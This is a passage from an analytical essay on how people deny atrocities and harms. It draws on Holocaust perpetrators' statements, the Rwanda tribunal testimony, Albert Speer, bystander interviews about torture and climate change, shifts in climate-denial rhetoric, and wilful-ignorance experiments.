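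A Luftwaffe lieutenant called Fried told an infantry officer, Bentz, that he had once had lunch with a Waffen-SS battalion in Poland and had an hour to spare. An SS officer invited him along, and he took a submachine gun and helped to kill 1,500 Jews. He explained that Jewish partisans had attacked the night before, which Sykes and Matza would call denial of the victim. But he then mentioned that women and children had been there too. He conceded only that it had not been very "pleasant".

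Bentz said that when Germans asked about atrocities in Poland, "we had to say that it was only a rumour", although he was convinced that the stories were all too true. He made this literal denial to outsiders but dropped it with a fellow officer. It was an ordinary lie, and a shamefaced one, since he also called the atrocities a blot on German history.

Neitzel and Welzer slightly overstated the case when they told Penguin Random House that no story, however absurd, met with disbelief, and that almost nobody replied that Germans didn't do such things. Stephen Tyas, in an article that EUCMH (2022) reposted, quotes a radio operator who had heard about the shooting of 15,000 Jews and said he wouldn't have believed it if someone had not shown him the filled-in pit. Tyas also quotes two generals who discussed a BBC broadcast in December 1943. Gerhard Bassenge reported its estimate of five million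 dead and seemed unsure how much of it to believe, and Georg Neuffer said he would have thought about three million. Although these men questioned a particular story or number, they accepted that Germans were murdering Jews on an enormous scale.

Literal denial, so common after the war, was very rare in these conversations. Moral objections were not much more common. MacGregor Knox, reviewing *Soldaten* for sehepunkte (2012), found that most of the misgivings were practical. The prisoners thought that shooting attractive women was a waste, that the corpses would contaminate the water, or that the murders were undiplomatic and would provoke revenge. Lieutenant General Heinrich Kittel became very agitated when he described men shooting three-year-olds at Daugavpils in Latvia, but according to Tyas, his main complaint was that the killers had chosen a site near the springs that supplied his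 drinking water. Kittel may have been hiding a moral objection, as people did when they complained about broken glass in 1938, though he had little reason to be so cautious with another captured general when the war was nearly lost.

A British intelligence officer who summarised the recordings after the war wrote that many prisoners thought the mistake was committing the atrocities openly, or before victory was certain, a view close to endorsement. Others disapproved but assumed that nobody could expect them to protest if it would seriously endanger their own positions. This may have been a fair assessment of the risk for an ordinary soldier, but for someone like Kittel it would have been implicatory denial. Neitzel and Welzer point out that a high-ranking officer had considerable opportunities to intervene. Full acknowledgement was rare. Major General Johannes Bruhn came close when he said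 that Germany deserved its defeat and that he was accusing himself as well.

It is hard to say how many of the prisoners approved of the killing. Neitzel and Welzer think that most were antisemitic but did not want to exterminate the Jews, and that ideology does not explain how they behaved. Knox replies that the book counts only the most blatant racist statements as ideology, and that men rarely state what everyone around them believes. He also cites American surveys from 1944 in which most prisoners supported Hitler. Knox is right that silence about race does not show that these men were free of racism, but neither that silence nor their support for Hitler shows that they approved of mass murder.

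Captivity also affected what the men said. According to the review of *Soldaten* in *Reviews in History*, the Allies planted informers to start conversations, and men locked up together for an unknown time had good reason not to quarrel. A listener who said nothing may therefore have been horrified. Some speakers were surely boasting. Browning points out that sailors, airmen and veterans of North Africa were overrepresented, while men with long service on the eastern front were underrepresented. Neitzel and Welzer conclude that practically all German soldiers knew or suspected that Germans were murdering Jews en masse. Their sample doesn't support so broad a claim, although men from the eastern front would presumably have known more.

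### "Special treatment"

Officials who wrote about the killing were much less direct than prisoners who talked about it. The SS and police used *Sonderbehandlung*, "special treatment", to mean killing people without trial. Cohen borrows the philosopher Hannah Arendt's term "language rules" for such substitutions. They are interpretive denials that superiors had already worded, so a clerk who typed "special treatment" did not have to think of a milder description himself.

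In June 1942 Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, told the head of the camp's building office, Karl Bischoff, to put up barracks for the belongings of murdered Jews. In a memorandum about the order, Bischoff used the phrase "for the special treatment of the Jews". The Auschwitz Museum thinks he probably wanted a formal basis for claiming the costs. His wording meant that whoever approved them did not have to read about murder.

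The people who used these words did not necessarily fool themselves. In March 1943 someone at Auschwitz wrote in a daily work report on one of the new crematoria that workers had concreted the floor "in the gas chamber". Himmler wrote "evacuation of the Jews" in his notes for his speech to SS generals at Posen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Himmler’s Pleasure at Killing of Jews Exhibited in Document*, but he said "extermination" in the speech itself. He was evidently willing to name the killing aloud but preferred not to write it down.

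Euphemisms also become less effective as more people learn what they mean. In April 1943 Himmler had the phrase "special treatment" in a statistical report on the Jews of Europe replaced with wording about Jews passing through camps, presumably because too many readers had learned what the old phrase meant. Once everyone in an office knows a euphemism, using it is no more self-deceiving than saying that someone has "passed away". But a railway clerk who saw "special treatment" once, on one form, might honestly have misunderstood it.

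Some officials described their whole job in this way. *A Small Town Near Auschwitz*, by the historian Mary Fulbrook, studies Udo Klausa, the chief civilian administrator of Będzin county. Klausa said he had been involved in "only administration". In practice he carried out policies that robbed, starved and uprooted the county's Jews before their deportation to Auschwitz. After the war he denied knowing about the deportations and murders of 1942, but also said he had gone back to the army to avoid "innocently becoming guilty". These claims conflict, because he can't have been escaping from something he didn't know about. His wife's letters from the time say his nerves were shattered, starting with the first major deportations in May 1942. The letters are better evidence that the deportations disturbed him than his own later account is, though he stayed in his post until December.

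### Defendants at the Rwanda tribunal

Criminologists have looked for Sykes and Matza's techniques of neutralization in genocide as well as in juvenile delinquency. In *Adjusting to Genocide* (1997), Alexander Alvarez applied them to ordinary Germans who took part in the Holocaust. He argued that these people had to neutralize their own values, which were incompatible with genocide, before they could take part. He also added a technique, "denial of humanity". The Nazis had portrayed Jews as less than human for years before the killing began, so the rule against murder no longer seemed to apply to Jews.

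As with the Ottoman officials who feared the Armenians, this is denial only if the killer half-knows that the belief is false. Alvarez's argument depends on there being such killers, and it isn't obvious how to recognise them.

The largest study of this kind concerns Rwanda, where Hutu extremists organised a genocide of the Tutsi minority in 1994. A United Nations tribunal tried 75 people. Bryant, Schimke and colleagues identified 47 defendants who had testified on their own behalf, obtained transcripts for 41, and analysed 27 of those in *Techniques of Neutralization and Identity Work Among Accused Genocide Perpetrators*. All 27 defendants were men, and many had been ministers, army officers, mayors or wealthy businessmen. Their testimony fills more than 10,000 pages.

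Bryant and colleagues first read 15 of the testimonies without a fixed list of categories, then drew up a list and used it to code all 27. Whenever they checked their coding against one another's, they agreed at least 70 per cent of the time. Some men had testified for a single day and others for 17, so the results are averages per eight-hour day of testimony:

| Technique | What the defendant claims | Uses per day |
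|---|---|---|
| Appeal to good character | He is a decent man who helped people | 6.84 |
| Condemnation of the condemners | His accusers are biased or dishonest | 3.12 |
| Denial of responsibility | He had no power over what happened | 1.81 |
| Victimization | He or his own group suffered too | 1.48 |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | He was obeying a higher authority | 0.30 |
| Denial of injury | No harm occurred | 0.13 |
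| Defence of necessity | He had to do it to survive | 0.10 |
| Denial of the victim | The victims were the wrongdoers | 0.09 |
| Metaphor of the ledger | His good deeds outweigh the bad | 0.06 |
| Denial of humanity | The victims were less than human | 0 |

Bryant and colleagues added good character and victimization because the older lists didn't cover much of what the defendants said. One businessman said he had been hiding Tutsis in his house and so could not have gone out to kill others.

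No defendant denied that mass violence had taken place, but they used the word "war" 8.56 times a day and "genocide" only 0.65 times. A former prosecutor accepted that there had been massacres in his area but would not call them genocide. Cohen would treat this refusal as interpretive denial, but Bryant and colleagues did not count it as denial of injury, so interpretive denial was more common than the table suggests. However, the word counts may exaggerate how common it was, because the government was fighting a real war against a Tutsi-led rebel army at the same time.

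People who denied responsibility made two different kinds of claim. A former mayor said that he had been an ordinary citizen with no authority to stop the killing, which is an implicatory denial. An army commander agreed that people had died but said that neither he nor his men were responsible. If he meant that his men had not done the killing, this is a literal denial of their part in it.

The courtroom affected the results even more than the coding did. Appeals to higher loyalties, necessity and the ledger all excuse an act the speaker admits, and few defendants admitted to anything. During the genocide a Rwandan radio station had called Tutsis cockroaches. No defendant repeated this to the judges, so the zero for denial of humanity shows only that the defendants knew how it would sound. The tribunal also acquitted eight of the 27, and if they were innocent, their denials of responsibility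 were true and shouldn't count as neutralization.

Bryant and colleagues accept that they cannot tell when the defendants first used these arguments. They suggest that the men were protecting their reputations as well as seeking lighter sentences. They cite the fact that appeals to good character were more common in the earlier trials, even though judges often reduced sentences for defendants who had helped victims. But any competent lawyer in the first trial could have guessed that saving Tutsis would count in a client's favour.

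Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations to the extermination camps, shows how far a defendant's account can differ from his real opinions. In Jerusalem in 1961 he presented himself as a minor official who had passed on orders. Arendt largely accepted this picture of a banal bureaucrat, but Browning notes that the court and many historians did not. Four years earlier, among sympathisers in Argentina, Eichmann had let a former SS man record him saying that he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews on their list. Someone with only the trial transcript would classify Eichmann under implicatory denial, but the recordings suggest that he endorsed the killing. He may have been showing off in Argentina, but he had much less reason to lie there than in Jerusalem.

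JTA's *Nuremberg Tribunal Hears German General Tell of Nazi Massacre* reported that Bruns described the Riga massacre again at Nuremberg in 1948. He testified as a witness, and a person who is not on trial can speak more freely in court.

### Albert Speer

Albert Speer was Hitler's architect and, from February 1942, his armaments minister. At Nuremberg in 1946 he accepted a share of responsibility for the regime's crimes because he had belonged to its leadership. But he resorted to literal denial about the worst of them, saying that he had not known about the extermination of the Jews. The judges sentenced him to twenty years in prison, mainly for using slave labour. His general admission of guilt helped to make him known as "the good Nazi".

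In his memoir *Inside the Third Reich* (1969), Speer described a visit in the summer of 1944 from his friend Karl Hanke, the Nazi leader of Lower Silesia. Hanke warned him never to visit a certain concentration camp in neighbouring Upper Silesia, which Speer thought must have been Auschwitz. Speer wrote that he did not question Hanke, Himmler or Hitler about it, because he did not want to know what was happening there. This confession of wilful ignorance seemed very frank, but it still implied that he hadn't known, and it placed his moral failure in 1944, by which time most of the victims were already dead.

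A private letter contradicts this account. In December 1971 Speer wrote to Hélène Jeanty, the widow of a Belgian resistance leader, that there was "no doubt" he had been present on 6 October 1943 when Himmler announced that all Jews would be killed. The letter came to light in the Mail & Guardian's *Letter proves Speer knew of Holocaust plan* (2007). In public Speer insisted he had left Posen before the speech. According to the newspaper, this alibi probably saved him from execution at Nuremberg, but he seems to have offered it only in the 1970s, after the historian Erich Goldhagen had drawn attention to the speech.

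In the same letter Speer asked who would believe that he had "suppressed this". He may have been describing the kind of half-knowledge that interested Cohen. But whatever he had forgotten by 1969, he remembered it in December 1971, so his later denials were lies.

Speer came closest to a public confession in a sworn statement of 1977, which appears in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Nuremberg Trials*. He said that Hitler had coldly declared over lunch that he was set to destroy the Jews in Europe, and that he, Speer, had not doubted Hitler's threats. He wrote that his main guilt lay in having "approved of" the persecution and murder of the Jews. The German word he used, *Billigung*, can mean either endorsement or tacit acceptance, and he later explained that he had meant looking away. In the same statement, he named another Nazi leader, Baldur von Schirach, as present at Himmler's speech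 of 6 October, but did not name himself.

Speer moved over the years from literal denial to wilful ignorance and then to partial acknowledgement, but he did not become steadily more honest. He was franker about Posen in his 1971 letter than under oath six years later. All his public versions focused on what he had known or failed to ask, as if he had been a bystander. Runge (2005), in *Speer war Initiator von Deportationen*, interviewed the historian Susanne Willems, who studied Speer's work in Berlin before he became a minister. His office drove Jewish tenants out of their flats to rehouse people whose homes stood in the way of his building plans. Willems describes him as an initiator of deportations from the city, so he knew about those deportations without being told by Hanke or Himmler.

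### Browning and Goldhagen on the same policemen

Historians have also disagreed about whether the killers of Reserve Police Battalion 101 had anything to deny. The battalion consisted of about 500 men from Hamburg, mostly middle-aged and working-class. In July 1942 its commander, Wilhelm Trapp, told them that they had to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a Polish village, and offered to excuse anyone who didn't feel up to it. Only about a dozen men accepted at once. In the 1960s prosecutors in Hamburg questioned many of the battalion's surviving members, and the interrogation records are the main source for two opposing books.

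In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Browning argued that the policemen killed mainly because of conformity, deference to authority and the roles they had taken on in an occupied country. He reported that they came back from Józefów shaken and angry, and drank heavily. Later massacres were easier for them, partly because auxiliaries did more of the shooting. On this account, the men believed murder was wrong, so excuses would have been useful to them.

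Daniel Goldhagen replied in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that the policemen killed because they thought it right, having learned a uniquely murderous antisemitism from German culture. They could have refused, since no German suffered serious punishment for declining to kill Jews, and many were gratuitously cruel. If he is right, any reluctance they later claimed was meant to sway the prosecutors.

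Goldhagen took one incident as a sign that the battalion's men were reluctant to kill Poles and eager to kill Jews. Ordered to shoot 200 Poles in reprisal for an attack, they shot 78 Polish Catholics and then 180 Jews. Browning answered that the difference may have come from government policy, which treated the two groups differently. He also accused Goldhagen of leaving out a case in which men from the battalion went to a village and killed elderly Poles just before a visit to the cinema.

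Goldhagen and Browning disagree more deeply about how to treat the interrogations. Goldhagen set aside every statement in which a man excused himself, unless other evidence confirmed it. This is a sensible precaution against lying, but it removes most of the evidence of reluctance before the argument starts. A policeman who said he had felt sick or ashamed was excusing himself, and few other sources could have confirmed his feelings. Browning accepted some of these statements when they seemed plausible, so he may have believed some skilful liars.

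Browning's account probably fits the battalion as a whole better than Goldhagen's, because Goldhagen's single cause has to explain men who behaved very differently. But the men's distress after Józefów is weaker evidence of conscience than it looks, since people can find it revolting to shoot someone at close range and still believe it has to be done. Browning noticed that most of the men who refused said they were too weak to shoot, not that shooting was wrong. They may have believed this, or it may have been the safest thing to say in front of their comrades. Knox says Browning eventually gave ideological hatred as much weight as authority and group solidarity.

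One of the policemen, a metalworker from Bremerhaven, told his interrogators that at Józefów he had tried to shoot only children. He said that the man next to him was shooting the mothers, and that he had reasoned a child could not live without its mother. If he told himself this in 1942, he still felt that killing children was wrong and needed a reason to do it. But he may have thought of it only in the 1960s, when he had to explain himself to a prosecutor.

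## How bystanders talk about harm they know of: interviews and fieldwork

Nobody can now find out whether the metalworker from Bremerhaven thought of his reason at Józefów or twenty years later. Researchers can avoid this problem by talking to people while the harm is still going on and before anyone has accused them. Most of these people are bystanders, who have much less to hide than he did as a policeman who had shot children. But they may also have thought about the matter much less, so a researcher who asks why they have done nothing may prompt them to invent an excuse.

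### People who receive the appeals

In his preface, Cohen imagines a nice couple in their thirties having coffee and croissants in London or New York. The newspaper reports another massacre in Rwanda, and the post brings a letter from Oxfam about starving children in Somalia and one from Amnesty about murdered street children in Brazil. Cohen wanted to know how the news affected the couple and what they did with it.

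But the project Cohen began in 1992, with a grant from the Ford Foundation, was mostly about the people who sent the letters. He interviewed human rights workers and journalists, studied press releases, advertisements and direct mail, and looked at the market research and advertising companies that worked for good causes. He concentrated on Amnesty because it was the only international human rights organisation trying to reach the wider public. The couple in his 1995 report were still imaginary.

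Seu (2010), in *'Doing denial'*, analysed how members of the public in focus groups talked about Amnesty's appeals. She sorted their reasons for not responding by whether they attacked the appeal itself, the campaigners who had sent it, or the action it recommended. Bruna Seu is a psychotherapist and academic in London, and Cohen thanks her in his book for guiding him on the psychology of denial, so her work is not a fully independent test of his ideas.

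People can make any of these attacks without disputing the facts. Someone can call a letter manipulative, or say that a petition won't change a general's mind, without doubting that the general's men torture people. Some of the complaints may be right, since charities do hire advertising agencies and many petitions achieve nothing. But someone who objects only to Amnesty can give to another organisation, and someone who thinks petitions are useless can look for a more effective way to help. If they don't, the complaint looks more like implicatory denial.

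Seu (2018), in *Denial and Acknowledgment in Public Responses to Information about Human Rights Violations*, distinguishes "I wish but I can't" from "I could but I won't". The first is an automatic switching off that protects a person who feels helpless or overwhelmed. The second is a deliberate turning away, which people feel they have to justify. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply to what people say in a focus group, because someone who won't help has a good reason to say that they can't.

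### Torture in Argentina and the United States

The sociologists Barbara Sutton and Kari Norgaard studied how people distance themselves from the knowledge that their own government tortures. They interviewed 20 people in Argentina and 20 in the United States, all members of civic, religious, community or political organisations. The Argentine interviews were about the military dictatorship of 1976 to 1983, and the American ones were about the "war on terror" after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

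In both countries they found people avoiding the subject, justifying the abuses, treating them as normal, keeping silent about them and denying them outright. They argued that patriotism, appeals to national security, and habits about what to discuss and with whom helped shape these reactions.

The comparison is useful because the two groups faced different risks. An Argentine who asked questions in 1977 risked disappearance, so silence may simply have been prudent. Americans who belonged to a church or a community group could discuss Guantánamo, the US prison camp in Cuba, without much danger. Fear of the state therefore doesn't explain their silence well, though they may have feared quarrelling with their neighbours.

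The Argentine interviews are weaker evidence because the interviewees were recalling events from many years earlier, like the elderly Germans whom Johnson and Reuband surveyed. The Argentines had also learned a new way of talking about the period. Sutton's later article, *Collective Memory and the Language of Human Rights*, describes how human rights organisations had worked since the dictatorship to establish the truth and keep its memory alive. Interviewees from across the political spectrum condemned torture, though in different terms. Someone who had defended the junta in 1978 would have found it much harder to say so by the time of the interviews.

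### A warm winter in Norway

*We Don't Really Want to Know* (Norgaard, 2006) describes an earlier and much longer study, on climate change. Norgaard spent a year, starting in June 2000, in Bygdaby, her name for a rural community of about 14,000 people in western Norway. She interviewed 46 people, including farmers, students, shopkeepers and members of six political parties, for an hour or two each. She also read the newspapers, watched the regional news and went to meetings, where she noted which subjects people did not discuss.

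She chose Norway to rule out some simpler explanations. Americans who do nothing about climate change may not know about it, think scientists disagree, lack money or take little interest in politics. Norwegians were rich, well educated and politically active, and tied with the Japanese for the highest newspaper readership in the world.

The weather that winter made climate change hard to miss. November was 5°C warmer than the thirty-year average, and the snow came about two months late. The ski resort spent 17 million kroner on snow-making equipment and opened on 26 December with one run of artificial snow between bare slopes. The ice on the lake was too thin for fishing, and a woman who walked on it fell through and drowned. Norgaard counted 34 stories about climate change published in Norway's three largest newspapers from November to January.

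Many people in Bygdaby made the connection themselves. Only one person told her he wasn't concerned about global warming, and a couple of others raised doubts. One doubter, a local politician called Lars, wasn't sure that pollution was responsible but thought people shouldn't take the chance. Yet the local newspaper did not discuss climate change, nor did the political, voluntary and environmental groups whose strategy meetings she attended.

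People in Bygdaby could mention climate change in small talk about the weather. They shook their heads, said *klimaendring* ("climate change") and said no more. Saying more was awkward because people expected one another to be optimistic, tough and in control, and the subject made them feel the opposite. According to the companion article *People want to protect themselves a little bit*, thinking about climate change made people feel afraid and helpless, and also guilty, because it threatened how they saw themselves and their country. Parents found it hard to discuss with their children.

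Eirik, a county employee in his early fifties, said he knew that flying was bad for the climate and often felt guilty about it. But he wanted his wife and children to have the same holidays as their friends, and thought that doing more for the climate might make his relationships with them more difficult.

Habits of attention also made it easy to avoid the subject. Bygdaby was full of monuments and traditions, and people joked that they had eyes in the backs of their heads. They talked comfortably about what had happened in the village 200 years ago, but seldom about what might happen in twenty years. They also concentrated on local events, a habit that a man called Soren compared to pulling a woollen hat down over one's shoulders.

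When people did discuss responsibility, they drew on several stories: Norway was a little country, it had been poor until recently, and the Americans were much worse. Norgaard objects that newspapers compared the two countries' total emissions, and that the difference per person was not so large. It was still considerable, since her figure of 42.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for Norway in 2001 comes to a little over 9 tonnes per person, while Americans emitted about 20. But these figures leave out the emissions from burning the oil and gas that Norway exported.

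The government and the oil industry went further, claiming that Norway could help the climate by producing more oil and gas because its products were cleaner than its competitors'. Norgaard calls all these stories interpretive denial, but in Cohen's terms only the story about cleaner oil clearly fits, because it presents drilling as climate policy. "We are a little country" is implicatory denial, since the speaker accepts the problem but leaves it to somebody else. The story about cleaner oil could be partly true if Norwegian gas replaced coal, though Norwegian critics replied that new gas power stations would still increase the emissions cuts Norway had to make to meet its obligations.

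Norgaard's book develops the idea of a "double reality", in which people keep their knowledge of climate change apart from ordinary life. The extract *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing* quotes Kjersti, a teacher at the agricultural school, who said "We live in one way, and we think in another" and called this a skill.

In the extract, a high-school student called Ingrid says that many people think "I can't do anything about it anyway". The 2006 article attributes the same words to Marit, a mother in her late thirties. This discrepancy is also a small reason for caution, because researchers often change names to protect people but don't usually change ages as well, and it matters somewhat whether an adult or a teenager feels powerless.

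Norgaard admits that she cannot prove people in Bygdaby failed to respond because of denial. They may have had more urgent things to think about. They do not seem to have been complacent. In a national survey in 2001, only 14 per cent of Norwegians expected the environment to improve, and 31 per cent expected it to get worse. Being busy explains the silence of a taxi driver better than the silence of an environmental group, which meets to discuss such things. The guilt people described is further evidence of denial, because people don't usually feel guilty about something they have just forgotten.

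Norgaard insists that people ignored climate change because they found the information too disturbing to absorb, not out of greed or inhumanity. But she also says that ignoring it protected Norway's oil wealth. A Norwegian who had calmly decided to keep the money would have been selfish but not in denial. Few of the people she quotes sound as if they had made that decision, though it would have been embarrassing to admit to an environmental sociologist.

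### How arguments about climate change have shifted

Harding (2015), in *Living in Denial*, a review of the book, says that the people of Bygdaby had little reason to mislead anyone else and mainly had motives to deceive themselves, unlike right-wing politicians who question the science in public. Such public arguments are easier to count, and researchers have used them to test whether people move to a new form of denial when the old one becomes hard to defend.

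*Mapping Emerging Climate Misinformation Playbooks in the Global South* (2026) describes Jeffrey Mazo's well-known list of four "stages" of climate denial: the climate isn't changing, humans aren't responsible, the change does no harm, and stopping it would be too difficult. John Cook later replaced the last stage with two claims, that the experts are unreliable and that the solutions won't work. The word "stages" implies that people go through the claims in order, but a list of arguments can't show that they do.

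For *The New Climate Denial* (2024), the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) collected transcripts of 12,058 YouTube videos about climate, dated from January 2018 to September 2023, from 96 channels known for denial. It split the transcripts into one-minute pieces and sorted them with a language model, which yielded 34,692 claims. "Old Denial", claims that the world isn't warming or that humans aren't the cause, fell from 65 per cent of the claims in 2018 to 30 per cent in 2023. The other claims, which CCDH calls "New Denial", rose from 35 to 70 per cent.

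These categories do not quite match Cohen's:

| Claim | Change in share of claims, 2018 to 2023 (percentage points) | Closest form of denial |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is not happening | −34.3 | Literal |
| Humans are not causing it | −0.8 | Literal |
| The effects are harmless or good | +1.6 | Interpretive |
| Climate solutions won't work | +21.4 | Implicatory |
| The science or the climate movement is unreliable | +12.0 | Literal or implicatory |

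Literal denial fell sharply, and nearly all of the fall was in claims about cold weather, a coming ice age or ice that wasn't melting. But the speakers did not move down the list one step at a time. The claim that humans aren't the cause kept almost the same share, and the claim that warming is harmless gained hardly any. The "solutions won't work" category also combines different claims. The claim that clean energy doesn't work rose by 10.8 points, and the claim that climate policies do harm rose by 8.1. A person who makes the second claim thinks that something can be done but shouldn't be.

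Attacks on scientists are not new either. Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, built the model that CCDH used and applied it to twenty years of material from conservative think tanks and blogs. They found that the think tanks and blogs had concentrated on attacking the integrity of climate science and scientists.

Two researchers checked 600 of the one-minute pieces, and both agreed with the model's choice in 78 per cent of cases. The model makes mistakes, but random ones would not produce a shift of 35 points. A bigger problem is that the data for 2023 stop in September. They leave out the start of the northern winter, when people are more likely to say it is too cold for global warming, and this probably exaggerates the fall a little.

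Money could also explain the shift. YouTube bans advertising on videos that deny warming or its human causes, but allows it on videos that attack solutions. Egypt Independent reported that CCDH suggested the new arguments might help creators get round the ban. But if the ban were the main cause, the claim that "humans are not causing it" should have fallen too, since the ban covers it as well as denial of warming. CCDH also found YouTube still running advertisements on forbidden videos, so creators had little reason to fear losing money. The speakers dropped the claims that anyone could check by looking outside, which fits the idea that they were responding to evidence.

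### Whether the same people changed

The overall share of New Denial can change without anyone changing their argument, because different people may be speaking. The psychologist Jordan Peterson, for example, rarely posted climate denial before 2021 and then posted a great deal, mostly of the new kind. His videos raised the share of New Denial, but he had not switched from an older position on the channel.

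Newcomers alone seem unlikely to explain the whole shift. If the channels active in 2018 had never changed, 65 of every 100 claims they made in 2023 would still have been Old Denial. To bring the overall share down to 30 per cent, newcomers who made only New Denial claims would have to add 117 claims for every 100 from the older channels (65 ÷ 217 = 30 per cent), or more than half of all claims. Fewer newcomers would be enough if some of the most stubborn older channels had stopped posting.

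At least one channel, BlazeTV, moved from mostly Old Denial to mostly New Denial over the period, although it has many presenters, so the shift may not reflect a change in any one person's views. Its founder, Glenn Beck, said in 2010 that there had been no warming for over a decade. In 2022 he said that the government was using climate change as an excuse to take power and knew that it would not kill millions. The later claim is partly interpretive denial and partly an attack on the critics, and is quite different from saying "nothing can be done".

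The evidence from the US Congress is mixed. Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, found that a growing proportion of speeches from 1994 to 2023 criticised the cost of climate solutions. But Krakoff and Fullerton, in *A natural language processing approach*, found that Republicans used more and more denialist language between 1987 and 2017, while fatalistic language increased gradually in both parties. Literal denial and fatalism therefore both increased for much of the period in which the evidence for climate change was getting stronger.

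The number of outright climate deniers in Congress fell from 150 to 139 and then to 123 over three successive Congresses, according to EcoWatch, and to 119 in the next, according to Center for American Progress' *Climate Deniers of the 119th Congress and the Second Trump Administration*. Fourteen of the 123 had lost, retired or taken other posts, and 13 deniers were among the new members. That would leave 122, so only about three others dropped off the list, and some of them may have died or resigned. Most of the change in the list between the last two Congresses therefore came from turnover, and hardly any deniers changed their position.

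Ordinary Republicans moved in the opposite direction. NZ Herald cites Gallup polls in which the share of Republicans who accepted that human pollution was driving climate change fell from 52 per cent in 2003 to 32 per cent about two decades later, while the share of Democrats rose from 68 to 88 per cent. This doesn't prove that individuals changed their minds either, because some people who accepted the science may have left the Republican Party. But the polls do show that literal denial can become more common in a group while the facts become harder to dispute, if the group's leaders and favourite channels keep disputing them.

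Better evidence can also lead to acknowledgement. *The Reality of Torture* analyses 40 congressional hearings on torture from 2003 to 2008, and finds that members of Congress began by playing down the allegations and ended by criticising the Bush administration's interrogation policies. The speakers had changed here too, since the Democrats took control of Congress in January 2007 and the majority party decides which hearings to hold.

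Professional persuaders therefore probably drop a literal denial once their audience can see that it is false. The counts provide much less support for the idea that an individual moves from literal to interpretive to implicatory denial. Cohen's experience in Jerusalem, where people went from disputing torture to finding it predictable, fits that idea better, but it was only his impression of the city.

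### Who decides what people should have done

In nearly all these studies, the researchers decided what a proper response would be. Seu treats an unanswered appeal as something that needs explaining, and Norgaard thinks people in Bygdaby ought to have acted on climate change. CCDH lists as denialist the claim that people need energy from fossil fuels or nuclear power, so an engineer who wanted to replace coal with nuclear reactors could count as a climate denier. This strengthens the complaint that implicatory denial is too broad a category.

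The objection is strong against CCDH but weaker against Norgaard, because many of her interviewees held the same standard, so she did not have to tell them what followed from the facts. Eirik himself said he should do more. An environmentally active man in his forties told her that everyone knew the problems were serious, and that nobody he knew, including himself, was bothered by them in daily life. The objection has more force against Seu's focus groups, where people had an appeal in front of them and may have felt they had to account for themselves.

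The interview studies also have small samples, and the researchers chose many participants because they were articulate or belonged to organisations. Forty or so interviews can show that well-informed people sometimes know of a harm, feel bad about it and keep it out of conversation, and how they do this, but not what proportion of Norwegians or Americans are in denial. Norgaard later did further work in the United States and, in the University of Sydney's *Implicatory denial* (2017), describes the same kind of socially organised denial in both countries. This finding would be more convincing if a researcher with different politics had also reported it.

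Some people in Bygdaby said they could do nothing, and they were partly right, since 14,000 people could not have brought back the snow. But Norway had tripled its oil and gas production in ten years, and Norwegians could vote. The local political groups could at least have put oil and gas production on the agenda for a meeting.

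## Experiments on avoiding, renaming and disowning harm

Norgaard could not tell for certain whether people in Bygdaby were in denial or just busy. An experimenter can sometimes separate such explanations by giving two groups choices that differ in only one way, but the harm involved has to be small or fake.

### Choosing not to look

In 2007 Dana, Weber and Kuang published an experiment on wilful ignorance that used a simple game. One player alone chooses between options A and B, and the choice decides how much money that player and a stranger receive.

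| | Player gets | Stranger gets if their interests conflict | Stranger gets if their interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In the open version, the player knows that choosing A over B gains them $1 and costs the stranger $4. Most players (74 per cent) chose B.

In the hidden version, a coin toss decides which column applies. The player sees their own payoffs but must click a button, which is free, to see the stranger's. About half the players left the stranger's payoffs hidden. Among players whose interests conflicted with the stranger's, only 37 per cent chose B, half the earlier share. All those in this group who had not looked took the $6.

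A player who looks and then acts fairly chooses B if interests conflict and A if they agree, earning $5.50 on average while the stranger always gets $5. A player who takes A without looking earns $6, and the stranger gets $3 on average. Not looking therefore gains the player 50 cents and costs the stranger $2, the same four dollars of harm for every dollar gained as in the open version. Anyone who refuses that trade in the open version should refuse it here too, unless not looking makes it easier to accept.

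Afterwards the player can truthfully say "I didn't know it would hurt anyone", much as Speer could after deciding not to ask about the camp in Upper Silesia. But the player knew there was a one in two chance of hurting someone.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, suspected that some players had not bothered to click. They reran the game with 54 students at Emory University, half of whom made the decisions. Players now had to open a folder labelled either "reveal" or "do not reveal", so looking took no more effort than not looking. Even the experimenters could not find out who had chosen what. In the open version, 78 per cent chose the fair option, compared with 22 per cent in the hidden version when interests conflicted.

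These percentages match seven out of nine players and two out of nine, which would be very small groups. If those were the counts, the published p-value of 0.028 comes from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.057. The replication is encouraging but would not be strong evidence by itself.

Many others have run the game. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. They found that 40 per cent of people avoided information they could easily have had, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when researchers provided the information. If the people who looked behaved as they would have if they had been given the information, the whole drop came from those who didn't look. In that case, about 39 per cent of the people who avoided the information (15.6 ÷ 40) would have been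 generous if someone had told them the facts.

Vu and colleagues think the evidence fits people looking for an excuse to be selfish while still thinking well of themselves. One of them, Shaul Shalvi, pointed out in IFLScience's *40 percent of people willingly choose ignorance* that people who chose to learn the consequences were 7 percentage points more likely to be altruistic. So people who choose to learn are probably somewhat kinder to begin with.

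But not looking leads to selfish choices whatever the motive. For a player who hasn't looked, the stranger's average payoff is $3 under either option, so A is better for the player and no worse for the stranger. A saint who wasn't paying attention would choose A too. Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, make this objection and tested it on 878 people recruited online. Each person made several decisions over ten days, some with all the payoffs visible and some with part of them hidden. In two of the three situations, none of the money was the participant's own:

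| Money divided between | Share who did not look | Shift in choices when people could avoid looking |
|---|---|---|
| The participant and a charity | 22.5% | 12.1 points |
| Two charities, with a fair option and an efficient one | 20.4% | 12.5 points |
| Two charities, with one option plainly better | 13.5% | 5.7 points |

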